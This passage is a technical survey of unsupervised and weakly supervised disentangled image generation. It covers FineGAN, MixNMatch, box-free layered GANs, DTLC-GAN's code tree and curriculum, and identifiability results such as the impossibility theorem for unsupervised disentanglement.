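FineGAN can also be used to group real photographs. Singh and colleagues trained two networks to predict $p$ and $c$ from generated images, used them to extract features from photographs, and grouped the features with $k$-means, a standard clustering algorithm. For birds, the groups had an NMI of 0.403 with the true species and an accuracy of 12.6%, compared with 0.297 and 6.1% for the best earlier clustering method, an enlarged version of DEPICT. Using the child features alone lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, so the shape features also helped. Singh and colleagues acknowledge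 that supervised recognition is far better.

The FineGAN paper lists three further limits. The user must set the numbers of parents and children, and in the paper's experiments the number of children matched the true number of classes. The discovered groups may also differ from the ones people use. Cars, for example, were grouped by colour rather than by model. Finally, the method needs bounding boxes, although patches from the borders of images gave reasonable results as a substitute in preliminary experiments.

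### MixNMatch: taking each factor from a photograph

FineGAN draws its codes at random, so a user cannot use it to copy the plumage in a photograph onto another bird. *MixNMatch* (Li, Singh and colleagues, 2020) adds four encoders that extract $z$, $b$, $p$ and $c$ from real images, so four photographs can supply the pose, background, shape and appearance of one new picture. Li and colleagues also explain that $z$ came to control pose because twenty parent codes are far too few to represent every outline a bird can present to a camera.

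Encoders trained only on generated images work less well on photographs, which look different. If the encoders instead learn by reconstructing photographs through the generator, the system can turn into an ordinary autoencoder whose codes no longer separate the factors.

MixNMatch instead uses discriminators that receive an image together with a code. With $x$ for a photograph, $y$ for a sampled code, $E$ for the encoder and $G$ for the generator, the objective is

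$$\min_{G,E}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x, E(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log(1 - D(G(y), y))].$$

The discriminator has to distinguish photographs paired with the codes the encoder extracts from them from generated images paired with the codes that produced them. When it fails, the encoder relates images to codes the same way the generator does.

FineGAN's tied codes cause a problem here because $b$ always equals $c$ in training, so the encoders for background and appearance would learn the same task. Real images also break this rule, since one bird species may appear against many backgrounds. Li and colleagues therefore gave each code its own discriminator, so that no discriminator could use the relationships between codes. They also trained the encoders on images generated from freely combined codes.

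An optional "feature mode" replaces $p$ and $z$ with a larger map of features from the parent stage. This map preserves the exact outline of the reference bird, which 20 shape codes cannot do.

To test the separation, Li and colleagues made 5,000 images that took appearance and background from one bird and shape and pose from another. They measured how far 15 points, such as the beak and tail, had moved from their positions in the shape reference. They also compared the colours around these points with those of the appearance reference. Both measures are errors, so lower is better.

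| Method | Shape error | Appearance error |
|---|---|---|
| FineGAN with encoders | 21.04 | 0.602 |
| MixNMatch, codes | 20.57 | 0.540 |
| MixNMatch, feature mode | 16.29 | 0.565 |
| MixNMatch, codes, no paired discriminators | 60.41 | 0.798 |

The paired discriminators are essential, but with codes alone, MixNMatch preserves shape hardly better than FineGAN. Most of the improvement in shape comes from the feature mode.

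FID fell to 9.17 on birds and 6.48 on cars, and clustering of birds improved slightly, to an NMI of 0.422 and an accuracy of 13.6%. MixNMatch still needs bounding boxes, and its backgrounds may lack large structures because the discriminator scores them patch by patch. It can also produce incomplete objects when a bird resembles its surroundings.

### What can replace the box

Without any information about the background, a layered generator can produce realistic images but fail to separate foreground from background. It can draw the whole scene in the background and leave the mask empty, draw everything in the foreground and make the mask cover the image, or draw the same scene in both layers, so that the mask has no effect on the image.

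In *Contrastive Fine-grained Class Clustering via Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kim and Ha (2021) retrained FineGAN using image borders instead of bounding boxes, a substitute that had looked reasonable in Singh and colleagues' preliminary experiments. The background generator drew the entire image. Clustering accuracy on birds was 6.9%, compared with 12.6% for the original FineGAN and 8.6% for InfoGAN in the same tests. Cropping may explain why this result disagrees with the preliminary experiments. The border of an image cropped to 1.5 times the bounding box is mostly background, but Singh and colleagues do not say whether their preliminary experiments kept this cropping.

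**Random shifts.** Bielski and Favaro (2019), in *Emergence of Object Segmentation in Perturbed Generative Models*, used the fact that an object can usually move a little without making a scene look wrong. Their generator, which later papers call PerturbGAN, produces a background $B$, a foreground $F$ and a mask $m$. The program then draws a small random shift $\Delta$ and combines the layers at each pixel $u$:

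$$\hat{x}[u] = (1 - m[u+\Delta])\,B[u] + m[u+\Delta]\,F[u+\Delta]$$

The generator has no access to $\Delta$, so its layers must fit together after any small shift. If the mask cuts a car in half, the shift pulls the halves apart and the discriminator can detect the break. A penalty on small masks rules out an empty mask.

On 64×64 images of cars, the masks reached an intersection over union of 0.685 against masks from a supervised network. Without the shift this fell to 0.039, and with shifts of up to a quarter of the image it was 0.144. Shifting therefore works, but only when the shifts are small. On birds the score was 0.380, below the 0.453 of GrabCut, an older segmentation algorithm. The layers also reduced image quality, with an FID of 30.9 at 128 pixels, compared with 21.7 for a version that generated the image in one piece.

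*OneGAN* (Benny and Wolf, 2019) gives the background discriminator a separate set of scenes that contain no object. It adds encoders and trains in phases, first to generate images and then also to reconstruct them. On birds, OneGAN's masks scored 55.5%, compared with 44.5% for a FineGAN with OneGAN's encoders added. Training on everything at once reduced OneGAN's score to 28.2%.

Such scenes are easy to collect for many subjects, but Benny and Wolf did not collect any. Instead, they used the bounding boxes to cut background patches out of a fifth of the images in the same datasets, and excluded those images from the object examples. The results show that the background and object examples can come from different photographs, but the experiments did not test how well the method works with backgrounds from other sources.

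Kim and Ha's own method, C3-GAN, randomly rotates, scales and moves the foreground before combining the layers. It also changes how the discriminator recovers the code, using contrastive training to pull each image towards the centre of its own category in feature space and away from the centres of the others. Accuracy on birds rose to 27.6%, more than twice FineGAN's, with an NMI of 0.53.

Both changes contribute to this gain. When Kim and Ha removed the random transformations, the layers no longer separated and accuracy fell to 16.6%. When they kept the transformations but removed the contrastive loss, accuracy fell to 14.5%. C3-GAN offers less control, however, because one code determines the whole class of bird and the noise determines both pose and background.

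**Independent layers.** Even with random shifts, traces of the object tend to appear in the background, such as a wheel behind a car. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *ILSGAN*, reduce the mutual information between the layers, the opposite of what InfoGAN does with its code and image. Their estimate for a batch of $N$ scenes is

$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(-\|b_i - f_i\|_1 + \|b_{k_i} - f_i\|_1\Big),$$

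where $f_i$ is the visible foreground of scene $i$, $b_i$ is the background hidden behind it, and $b_{k_i}$ is the corresponding part of a randomly chosen scene. The estimate is high when a foreground resembles its own background more than it resembles other backgrounds. A matching term compares the visible background with the hidden part of the foreground.

ILSGAN keeps the random shift and the minimum mask size. Its masks scored 72.1% on birds, 81.2% on cars and 86.3% on dogs. Its FID on birds was 8.7, but this cannot be compared with FineGAN's 11.25 because FID depends heavily on the test set-up. For example, Benny and Wolf measured an FID of 23.0 for FineGAN on the same bird dataset.

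*BlobGAN* (Epstein, Park and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single mask with a set of movable ellipses, or blobs. A network turns the noise into each blob's position, size, aspect ratio and angle, along with features for its structure and style. A decoder based on StyleGAN2 turns the blobs into an image. Small random changes to the blobs during training, of about 10 pixels in a 256-pixel image, serve a similar purpose to Bielski and Favaro's shift.

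BlobGAN, trained on bedrooms with ten blobs, learned to use particular blobs for particular kinds of object. A user can move or remove a bed, copy a ceiling fan, or transfer a window from another room. Its FID was 3.43, better than StyleGAN2's 3.85, although it covered slightly less of the variety in the data. Not every combination works, because furniture and layout depend on each other. When Epstein and colleagues gave rooms the styles of randomly chosen rooms, FID was 8.10. Choosing compatible rooms reduced it to 4.59.

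A method can produce better masks without giving more control over the generated image. The mask scores below come from tests on different splits of the bird photographs, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | In place of boxes | Mask score, birds | What a user can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineGAN | (uses boxes) | 44.5% | Background, shape, appearance, pose |
| PerturbGAN | Random shifts | 38.0% | One noise vector for everything |
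| OneGAN | Background images | 55.5% | Shape together with background, appearance, pose |
| C3-GAN | Random transformations | Not reported | Class of object, noise for the rest |
| ILSGAN | Shifts and independent layers | 72.1% | One noise vector for everything |
| BlobGAN | Movable blobs | Not tested on birds | Place, size and style of each blob |

ILSGAN has the best masks in the table but no separate codes for background, shape and appearance. None of the box-free methods offers all four of FineGAN's controls.

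### Separation without a generator

*Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) treats separating objects from background as a task in itself, without generating images from a code. It uses slot attention, which divides an image's features among a small set of vectors, ideally one per object. It first clusters the features into foreground and background. On everyday scenes from the VOC and COCO datasets, the method separated them more accurately than the earlier slot methods DINOSAUR and SPOT, which often included background in the object. Without approximate masks to guide training, it tended to split single objects into pieces.

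*Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence* (Baker, Emigh and Brockmeier, 2025) again uses background-only images, and classes them as weak supervision because someone has to mark which images contain an object. Its network cuts the object out of one image and pastes it onto a different type of background. Training compares the results with real images that have that type of background. A mask that covered the whole image would bring the old background along, so the comparison penalises it. On birds, the method scored only 35.6%, about half of ILSGAN's result.

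It was designed for sonar images, where it found shipwrecks with an average overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.41 for a supervised network of the same general design. When Baker and colleagues trained ILSGAN on the sonar images with its published settings, it generated realistic pictures but almost empty masks. They attribute the empty masks to the wrecks looking much like the surrounding seabed.

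## DTLC-GAN: class labels and a training curriculum for a tree of codes

Singh and colleagues gave FineGAN two levels of codes and decided in advance what each would control. Kaneko, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018) proposed a tree of codes in *Generative Adversarial Image Synthesis with Decision Tree Latent Controller*. Their tree can have more than two levels, and they built it without fixing the meaning of each code beforehand. With this tree, a user who wants a face with glasses might first choose between clear glasses and sunglasses, then between thin and thick rims.

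DTLC-GAN has two versions. The unsupervised version uses only images. The weakly supervised version also uses labels for the top level of the tree, but learns the lower levels without labels. Both versions use a curriculum that introduces the levels from top to bottom.

### One sample through the tree

Each node of the tree has a categorical code, written as a list in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Each entry corresponds to one child node. The program first draws a code for every node, with all values equally likely. It then works down from the top, multiplying each child's code by the parent's entry for that child:

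$$\hat{c}_{l+1}^{\,n,i} = \hat{c}_l^{\,n(i)}\; c_{l+1}^{\,n,i}$$

Here $c_{l+1}^{\,n,i}$ is the code drawn for child $i$ of node $n$ in layer $l$, and $\hat{c}_l^{\,n(i)}$ is entry $i$ of the parent's code. If that entry is 1, the child keeps its code. If it is 0, the child's code and the codes of all its descendants become all zeros.

A tree with three layers and two branches at each node has one node at the top, two in the middle and four at the bottom. One draw might go as follows:

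| Layer | Codes drawn | Codes after switching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) |

The top code selects the first middle node and switches off the second. The first middle node then selects its second child. The generator receives only the noise $z$ and the bottom row after switching, which is eight numbers with a 1 in third place.

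An InfoGAN with a single eight-valued code would receive the same input. The hierarchy therefore has to come from training, which must make codes on the same branch produce similar images. Kaneko and colleagues trained this small tree on the 4s and 5s from MNIST, without labels. The top layer separated the two digits, and one middle node separated narrow 4s from wide ones.

The bottom layer can also consist of continuous codes. On rendered 3D faces, a top code with five values controlled the pose, and the continuous code below each value controlled variations specific to that pose. In an InfoGAN with one categorical and one continuous code, the continuous code controlled the direction of the light in every pose.

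### The information term for each branch

As in InfoGAN, training rewards codes that a network can recover from the image. The difference is that DTLC-GAN measures the information in a child code $c$ given its parent code $p$. Kaneko and colleagues call this hierarchical conditional mutual information. Its lower bound is InfoGAN's with every term conditioned on $p$:

$$I(c;\, G(\hat{c}_L, z) \mid p) \;\ge\; H(c \mid p) + \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(c|p),\; x \sim G(\hat{c}_L, z)}\big[\log Q(c \mid x, p)\big]$$

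$L$ is the number of layers, $\hat{c}_L$ is the bottom row that the generator receives, and $Q$ is the network that estimates the child code from the image. An active node with two branches can contribute at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the bound, and an inactive node contributes nothing.

The full objective adds up these terms, without the constant entropies, for every layer below the top:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} - \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 - \sum_{l=2}^{L} \lambda_l\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{HCMI}}(G, Q_l)$$

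The generator and the $Q$ networks minimise this objective, and the discriminator maximises it. $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the term for the top layer, and each $\lambda$ sets the weight of a layer. As in InfoGAN, the extra networks add little computation.

These terms do not ensure that the top layer captures the broad differences. In the small tree, the three layers can carry at most $\ln 2 + \ln 2 + \ln 2 = \ln 8$ of information. A generator that produces eight recognisable kinds of image reaches this maximum regardless of how it arranges them on the tree. For example, it could mix 4s and 5s on both main branches and separate them only in the bottom layer.

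### The top layer, with and without labels

The top code has no parent, so it needs a different term. The unsupervised version uses InfoGAN's. The weakly supervised version uses an auxiliary classifier, a technique that Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, introduced for generating images of a chosen class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AC}} = \mathbb{E}_{c_1 \sim P(c_1),\; x \sim G(\hat{c}_L, z)}[\log Q_1(c_1 \mid x)] + \mathbb{E}_{(c_1, x) \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log Q_1(c_1 \mid x)]$$

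The first part is InfoGAN's term. The second uses the labels to train $Q_1$ to classify real images. This second part does not depend on the generator's weights, but it determines what $Q_1$ recognises. If $Q_1$ has learned from real images that value 3 means "cat", the generator can raise the first part only by producing cats for that value. Without labels, value 3 could come to represent any feature of the images.

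In the original method, AC-GAN, the generator receives a class label and noise. Odena and colleagues kept the noise fixed and changed the label from one bird species to another. The bird's position, the layout and the background stayed largely the same, so the label controlled the species separately from these features.

They also generated 128×128 images of all 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Quality fell as the number of classes grew, so they trained 100 separate AC-GANs on ten classes each. Even then, an Inception classifier recognised the intended class in only 10.1% of the generated images, compared with 81% of real images at that size.

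Images within a class were also too similar. Odena and colleagues measured this with a multi-scale form of structural similarity (SSIM), a score that approximates how alike two images look to a person. Pairs of generated images averaged 0.18, compared with 0.05 for pairs of real images.

*Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (2019) attributes the low diversity to a missing entropy term. The classifier loss rewards images that clearly belong to their class but doesn't penalise the generator for avoiding ambiguous ones, so the generated images stay away from the boundaries between classes, even where real images lie close to them. *Rebooting ACGAN* (Kang, Shim and colleagues, 2021) traces early collapse in training to exploding gradients in the classifier. It prevents this by scaling the classifier's input vectors to unit length, and adds a loss that uses relationships between the labelled images.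 The resulting model worked on all of ImageNet.

### The curriculum

If every layer of DTLC-GAN trains from the start, the network must simultaneously learn to give the codes within each layer different effects and to divide the images from coarse to fine across layers. A lower code can then end up controlling a broad difference that the top code should control, while the top code controls a detail. Random changes in the lower codes also make the top code's effect harder to learn.

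The curriculum has two parts. In the first, training begins with the ordinary GAN loss and the loss term for the top layer, then adds the terms for the lower layers one at a time.

The second part applies to the codes. Until a layer's turn comes, the program holds its codes at their average value, which is $1/k$ for each entry of a code with $k$ branches and 0 for a continuous code. For the sample traced above, the generator's input changes as follows:

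| Stage | Layers with a loss | Input to the generator | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | Top, middle | (0, 0, ½, ½, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | All | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 8 |

In the first stage, the tree can encode only one distinction, and all other variation comes from the noise. The second stage starts with a generator that already makes this distinction, so the middle codes can subdivide the existing groups. The first distinction may not be the broadest one, because mutual information is equally high for any difference that $Q$ can detect.

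The weakly supervised version starts with the top two layers because the labels already define the top one. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, Kaneko and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps, adding the third layer after 20,000 and the fourth after 40,000. On MNIST, without labels, they trained for 10,000 steps, adding a layer at each of steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000.

### Testing the curriculum

Kaneko and colleagues compared three training schedules on four-layer trees: no curriculum, the curriculum for losses alone, and the full curriculum. The MNIST tree was trained without labels and had ten branches at the top and two at every node below. The CIFAR-10 tree had ten branches at the top and three at every node below, and its top layer was trained with the ten class labels.

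The DTLC-GAN paper measured how much each layer of codes changes the image. Each layer's score was the average structural similarity (SSIM) over 50,000 pairs of generated images. The two images in a pair shared the same noise and higher-layer codes, but had random codes in that layer and below. In a tree ordered from coarse to fine, similarity should rise with each lower layer, because less of the image is left to change.

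On both datasets, only the full curriculum produced this order. Adding the losses gradually was not enough while the lower codes still varied at random. The CIFAR-10 result also shows that labels for the top layer do not prevent confusion among the three layers below. But SSIM measures only the size of a change, so it cannot show whether a layer has a meaning a person would recognise.

Kaneko and colleagues therefore asked people to compare images. Participants saw a set of generated images and two altered sets, one with a different second-layer code and the other with a different fourth-layer code. They chose the altered set closer in meaning to the original, or answered that the two were equally close. If the tree is well ordered, the set with the fourth-layer change should be closer. The table gives the percentage of answers that chose that set. WGAN-GP is a more stable way of training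 a GAN.

| Model and dataset | Labels | No curriculum | Full curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTLC-GAN, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 36.2 | 78.7 |
| With WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | No | 50.7 | 83.3 |
| With WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| With WGAN-GP, Tiny ImageNet | No | 33.2 | 80.4 |

The curriculum helped in every case, though least in the labelled model with WGAN-GP.

An experiment on artificial data tested whether the method can recover a known hierarchy. The data were points in ten clusters around a circle, each made up of two smaller clusters. With the curriculum, the top code matched the ten clusters and the second layer divided each in two. Without the curriculum, the groups were uneven and did not form a hierarchy. InfoGAN also failed to recover the hierarchy, both with one 20-valued code and with two ten-valued codes.

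The same comparison on MNIST gave a similar result. With one 20-valued code, InfoGAN found recognisable groups but no relationship between them. With two 10-valued codes, it found nothing interpretable, probably because both codes competed to represent the digit. A two-layer DTLC-GAN learned the digits and then two variants of each.

### 270 categories from ten labels

The CIFAR-10 tree has $10 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 270$ end points. The labels define the ten classes at the top, and training must find the 27 variants of each. The user sets these numbers in advance, as with InfoGAN's categories, so they are not learned from the data. Kaneko and colleagues also trained a tree of the same size without labels, using WGAN-GP.

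Adding layers did not reduce image quality. The table gives the Inception Score, where higher is better, for models trained with WGAN-GP. The one-layer models trained without labels are InfoGANs, and those trained with labels are AC-GANs.

| Layers | CIFAR-10, no labels | CIFAR-10, labels | Tiny ImageNet, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.97 | 8.42 | 8.33 |
| 2 | 8.03 | 8.44 | 8.34 |
| 3 | 8.15 | 8.56 | 8.41 |
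| 4 | 8.22 | 8.80 | 8.51 |

The score of 8.80 was higher than 8.59, the best earlier CIFAR-10 result that the paper lists. Most single steps in the table are about as large as the stated uncertainty of roughly 0.1, but the scores rise with depth in all three columns. With four layers, using labels raises the score by another 0.58.

With a simpler network, the differences nearly disappeared. AC-GAN scored 7.41 and a five-layer DTLC-GAN scored 7.51. Odena and colleagues had reported 8.25 for their own AC-GAN on CIFAR-10, after trying 27 configurations. The network and its tuning can affect this score more than the tree does.

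The benefit was clearer when Kaneko and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled images from each generator and tested it on real ones. The classifier's accuracy was 51.0% when trained on images from AC-GAN, 58.9% when trained on images from the five-layer DTLC-GAN, and 85.8% when trained on real images.

On the celebrity photographs of CelebA, the labels recorded only whether a face had a certain attribute, such as glasses. The tree branched only where the attribute was present, so it learned different kinds of glasses but did not subdivide faces without them. To test the layers, Kaneko and colleagues used the predicted codes to search for photographs with similar glasses, then measured SSIM in the part of the image where glasses appear. SSIM rose from 0.188 with the top code alone to 0.257 with the second layer added, but only to 0.266 and 0.267 with the third and fourth.

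The unsupervised version is less predictable on complex images. When Kaneko and colleagues trained it twice on faces from different starting points, one model learned hair styles and the other learned poses. Both are reasonable ways to divide the faces, and without labels the result depends on the starting point. Class labels fix what the top layer's codes represent, but the layers below can still divide each class in any way.

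### Hierarchies at higher resolution

All of these images were small, and the largest, from CelebA, were 64×64 pixels. MNIST digits measure 28×28, and the CIFAR-10 photographs and 3D faces 32×32. Kaneko and colleagues reduced Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, to 32×32 to save training time. The experiments do not show, then, whether the curriculum would still order the layers on much more detailed images. Later work on larger images kept the idea of a hierarchy but changed the design.

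*GAN-Tree* (Kundu, Gor and colleagues, 2019) gives each node of an unsupervised tree its own GAN. The first GAN learns the whole dataset. To split a node, the program sets up two separate Gaussian distributions and trains an encoder to place each image near one of them. Once an image is close enough, its assignment becomes final. Two new generators then learn one group each. The program next splits the node whose model fits its images worst. The procedure itself produces the nesting, because a child learns only from its parent's images.

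On ImageNet at 128×128, the first split separated scenery and objects on dark backgrounds from greenery and objects on light backgrounds. The dark side then divided mainly into scenery and animals. The tree was coarse to fine, but its first split depended heavily on the background, which people wouldn't normally use first to sort objects. FID fell from 42.5 with one generator to 27.1 with five, while the number of parameters rose from 50 million to 210 million. DTLC-GAN, by contrast, uses a single generator for the whole tree.

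*TreeGAN* (Zhang, Mou and Xie, 2020) starts from a class hierarchy that people have already defined, so it does not have to discover one. It gives classes that are close in the hierarchy similar representations. This can help the generator share what it learns between related classes, but the method requires more supervision than DTLC-GAN and is not designed to find new subtypes.

*Hierarchical Clustering for Conditional Diffusion in Image Generation* (da Silva Gonçalves, Manduchi and colleagues, 2024) carries the idea over to diffusion models. The method grows a tree inside a VAE without labels. It adds two end points at a time and freezes the rest of the tree while the new part trains, which resembles DTLC-GAN's curriculum. A diffusion model then sharpens the VAE's blurred images. On CIFAR-10, whose images are also only 32×32, the diffusion step lowered FID from 188.0 to 17.8, and the groups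 matched the true classes with 50.1% accuracy.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFi-UCGen*, generated 512×512 images without labels by learning coarse and fine codes in separate models. The first stage trains a GAN on 64×64 images with five binary codes, which give 32 coarse groups. The second adds fine codes to a diffusion model that generates the final images. On 512×512 flower photographs, FID was 15.4 with randomly drawn codes, compared with 41.2 for the best of four GANs they retrained. The coarse groups had an NMI of 0.51 with the flower species but only 0.25 with the bird species in CUB, where 32 groups cannot separate 200 species.

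In DTLC-GAN, each child code belongs to one parent and can have a meaning that applies only under that parent. The fine codes in CoFi-UCGen do not form a tree, because each one moves the diffusion model's features along the same learned direction in every coarse group.

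## What counts as weak supervision, and what it guarantees

Singh and colleagues call FineGAN unsupervised, although it needs bounding boxes. But Chrysos, Kossaifi and colleagues (2020) write in *Unsupervised Controllable Generation with Self-Training* that both FineGAN and DTLC-GAN "use some form of weak supervision". The distinction matters because images alone cannot, in general, determine which factor each code should control. Information about individual images can determine this for some codes, while an inductive bias helps only if it suits the data.

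### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved that if a code $z$ has at least two components and they are independent, so that $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, then there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$ and $\partial f_i / \partial z_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere for every $i$ and $j$. Changing any one component of $z$ therefore changes every component of $f(z)$.

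Suppose a generator $G$ makes images from $z$. A second generator can take $\hat z = f(z)$ as its code, invert $f$, and then run $G$. Both produce the same images with the same probabilities. A representation disentangled with respect to $z$ is entangled with respect to $\hat z$. A method that receives only images has the same input in both cases, so it must fail for at least one of them.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with unlimited data, so a larger dataset does not help.

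The proof builds $f$ in four steps:

1. Replace each component by its percentile, $g_i(z_i) = P(Z_i \le z_i)$. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard normal variable. Call this map $h$.
3. Multiply the vector by an orthogonal matrix $A$ that has no zero entries. Independent standard normal variables remain independent and standard normal.
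4. Undo steps 2 and 1.

In one formula,

$$f(z) = g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(A\,h(g(z)))\big).$$

Only $A$ mixes the components, since the other steps treat each one separately. A suitable matrix is $A = I - 2vv^\top$, where $v$ is a unit vector with first entry $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and all other entries equal to one another. Each $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix, so there are infinitely many such matrices.

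The construction also works for uniform codes, which InfoGAN uses for its continuous factors. For example, two codes between 0 and 1 both start at 0.50, and the first is raised to 0.84. Step 2 turns the pair into roughly (1, 0), and a 45-degree rotation turns that into (0.71, 0.71). Undoing the first two steps gives 0.76 for both new codes, so changing one original code has moved both new ones by the same amount.

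### Undoing a rotation inside the generator

With Gaussian codes, only the rotation is needed. It can turn any disentangled portrait generator into an entangled one like the earlier example. Let $c_1$ control pose and $c_2$ hair colour. The new generator receives the codes rotated by 45 degrees,

$$c_1' = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad c_2' = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{\sqrt 2},$$

and its first layer reverses the rotation. The rest of the network is unchanged. Raising $c_1'$ by 1 again moves both pose and hair colour by about 0.71.

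Mutual information is the same for both generators, $I(c'; x) = I(c; x)$, because the old and new codes determine each other exactly. For example, suppose that after seeing a portrait an observer can estimate each original code with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.1. Each code then carries $\tfrac12 \ln(1/0.01) \approx 2.30$ nats of information, or 4.61 in total. The errors in the rotated codes are also independent with standard deviation 0.1, so the total is again 4.61.

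InfoGAN's bound can differ slightly from the true mutual information here, because its network $Q$ predicts each continuous code separately. Suppose the error is 0.1 for pose and 0.3 for hair colour. The errors in the rotated codes are then correlated, and separate predictions cannot represent that correlation. The best bound falls from 3.51 to 3.00, although the mutual information stays the same. The form of $Q$ gives InfoGAN some preference for unmixed codes when one factor is easier to predict than the other. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental finding.

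The theorem does not cover the categorical codes that FineGAN and DTLC-GAN use, because they have no density, but a similar example is easy to construct. Suppose two binary codes are independent and equally likely to take either value. The first sets whether a head faces left or right, and the second sets whether the hair is dark or light. If we replace the second code with one that records whether the two original codes are equal, the new pair is also independent and equally likely to take either value, and it carries the same $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. But switching the first code while holding the new second code fixed changes both the head's direction and the hair colour.

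### What additional structure can achieve

The theorem concerns arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real images are not arbitrary. Training may favour one of the equivalent solutions, and the structure of real data may make that solution the right one. Success then requires a model bias that fits the dataset. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) restates the theorem with the same qualification.

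Researchers have since tried to establish which structures are sufficient for identifiability, meaning that the data determine the factors uniquely, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. The classical example is independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers independent signals from mixtures of them. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) explains that independence is not enough by itself, and that linear ICA also assumes a linear mixture. The signals must be non-Gaussian too, because otherwise the rotation above would go undetected.

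Generators are far from linear, and *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes extra information as a central way to restore identifiability in the nonlinear case. The standard results use an observed variable that changes the distribution of the factors, such as the period in which each measurement was taken. This variable is a form of supervision because it adds information about individual examples.

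Other results use only the observations and restrict how the factors produce them. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require different factors to change the image in perpendicular directions:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial z_i}^{\!\top} \frac{\partial G}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

In the portrait example, let $a$ be the pixel change caused by a small change in pose and $b$ the pixel change caused by a small change in hair colour, and suppose $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular. The rotated codes change the pixels by $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt2$, whose inner product is $(\|b\|^2 - \|a\|^2)/2$. The requirement therefore excludes the rotated generator unless pose and hair colour affect the pixels equally strongly.

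Simon and colleagues prove identifiability in two cases, under further technical conditions. In one, the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian. In the other, the factors may be correlated, but every combination of their values must be possible. They illustrate the second case with a ball on a rectangular field. The ball's horizontal and vertical coordinates can take every combination of values, but its distance and angle from the centre cannot, because the largest distances occur only towards the corners.

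They tested the theory by training 720 invertible networks called normalizing flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Without the constraint, the networks fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors. Adding the constraint often made recovery close to perfect, even for correlated factors. The artificial data was designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

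Another experiment by Simon and colleagues helps explain why VAEs sometimes disentangle factors without labels. The usual VAE encoder gives each code its own independent error, which indirectly encourages the codes to have perpendicular effects. They replaced this encoder with a more flexible one in a $\beta$-VAE (a VAE with a stronger KL penalty). Average MIG fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites, and from 0.228 to 0.062 on 3DShapes, a set of rendered rooms. The pressure towards independent codes was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference.

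*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) offers several alternative conditions on the generator. One requires each factor to affect its own set of pixels. Another allows the sets to overlap as long as neither contains the other, and adds conditions on how many pixels each code affects. Neither suits lighting and hair colour in a portrait, since lighting changes almost every pixel, including the hair.

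*On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) instead assumes that the factors' joint density jumps abruptly along each factor, at positions that do not depend on the other factors. These jumps can act as landmarks under any smooth, invertible mapping. They identify only the range a factor's value falls into, not the exact value.

*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) studies codes drawn from a mixture of Gaussians and mappings that are linear on each of several regions, as in many neural networks. Unlike a single standard Gaussian, which looks the same after any rotation, a suitably uneven mixture changes when rotated, and two components are generally enough for this. Nobody has to label which component an example came from. However, the main theorem recovers the code only up to a linear change and a shift, so the recovered coordinates could still mix pose with hair colour. Ruling this out requires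 the coordinates to be independent within each component. The theory also assumes that the code has as many coordinates as there are observed values, but an image has far more pixels than its code has coordinates.

Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Their result is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the theorem covers arbitrary generative models and their result covers only a restricted class. In practice, it is hard to know whether a dataset belongs to that class. For example, a set of portraits without long-haired men lacks one of the combinations of attributes that their second case requires. A user can force a generator to obey a constraint, but cannot tell from the images alone whether the factors of interest also obey it.

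### Consistency and restrictiveness

In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked what additional information can guarantee, regardless of the data's structure. They first split disentanglement into two properties. Let $I$ be a set of factors, $Z_I$ the codes meant to control them, and $Z_{\setminus I}$ all the other codes. Let $e^*$ be an ideal measuring device that returns the true factors of any image.

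The codes $Z_I$ are consistent if the factors in $I$ stay the same whenever $Z_I$ is fixed and the other codes are drawn again:

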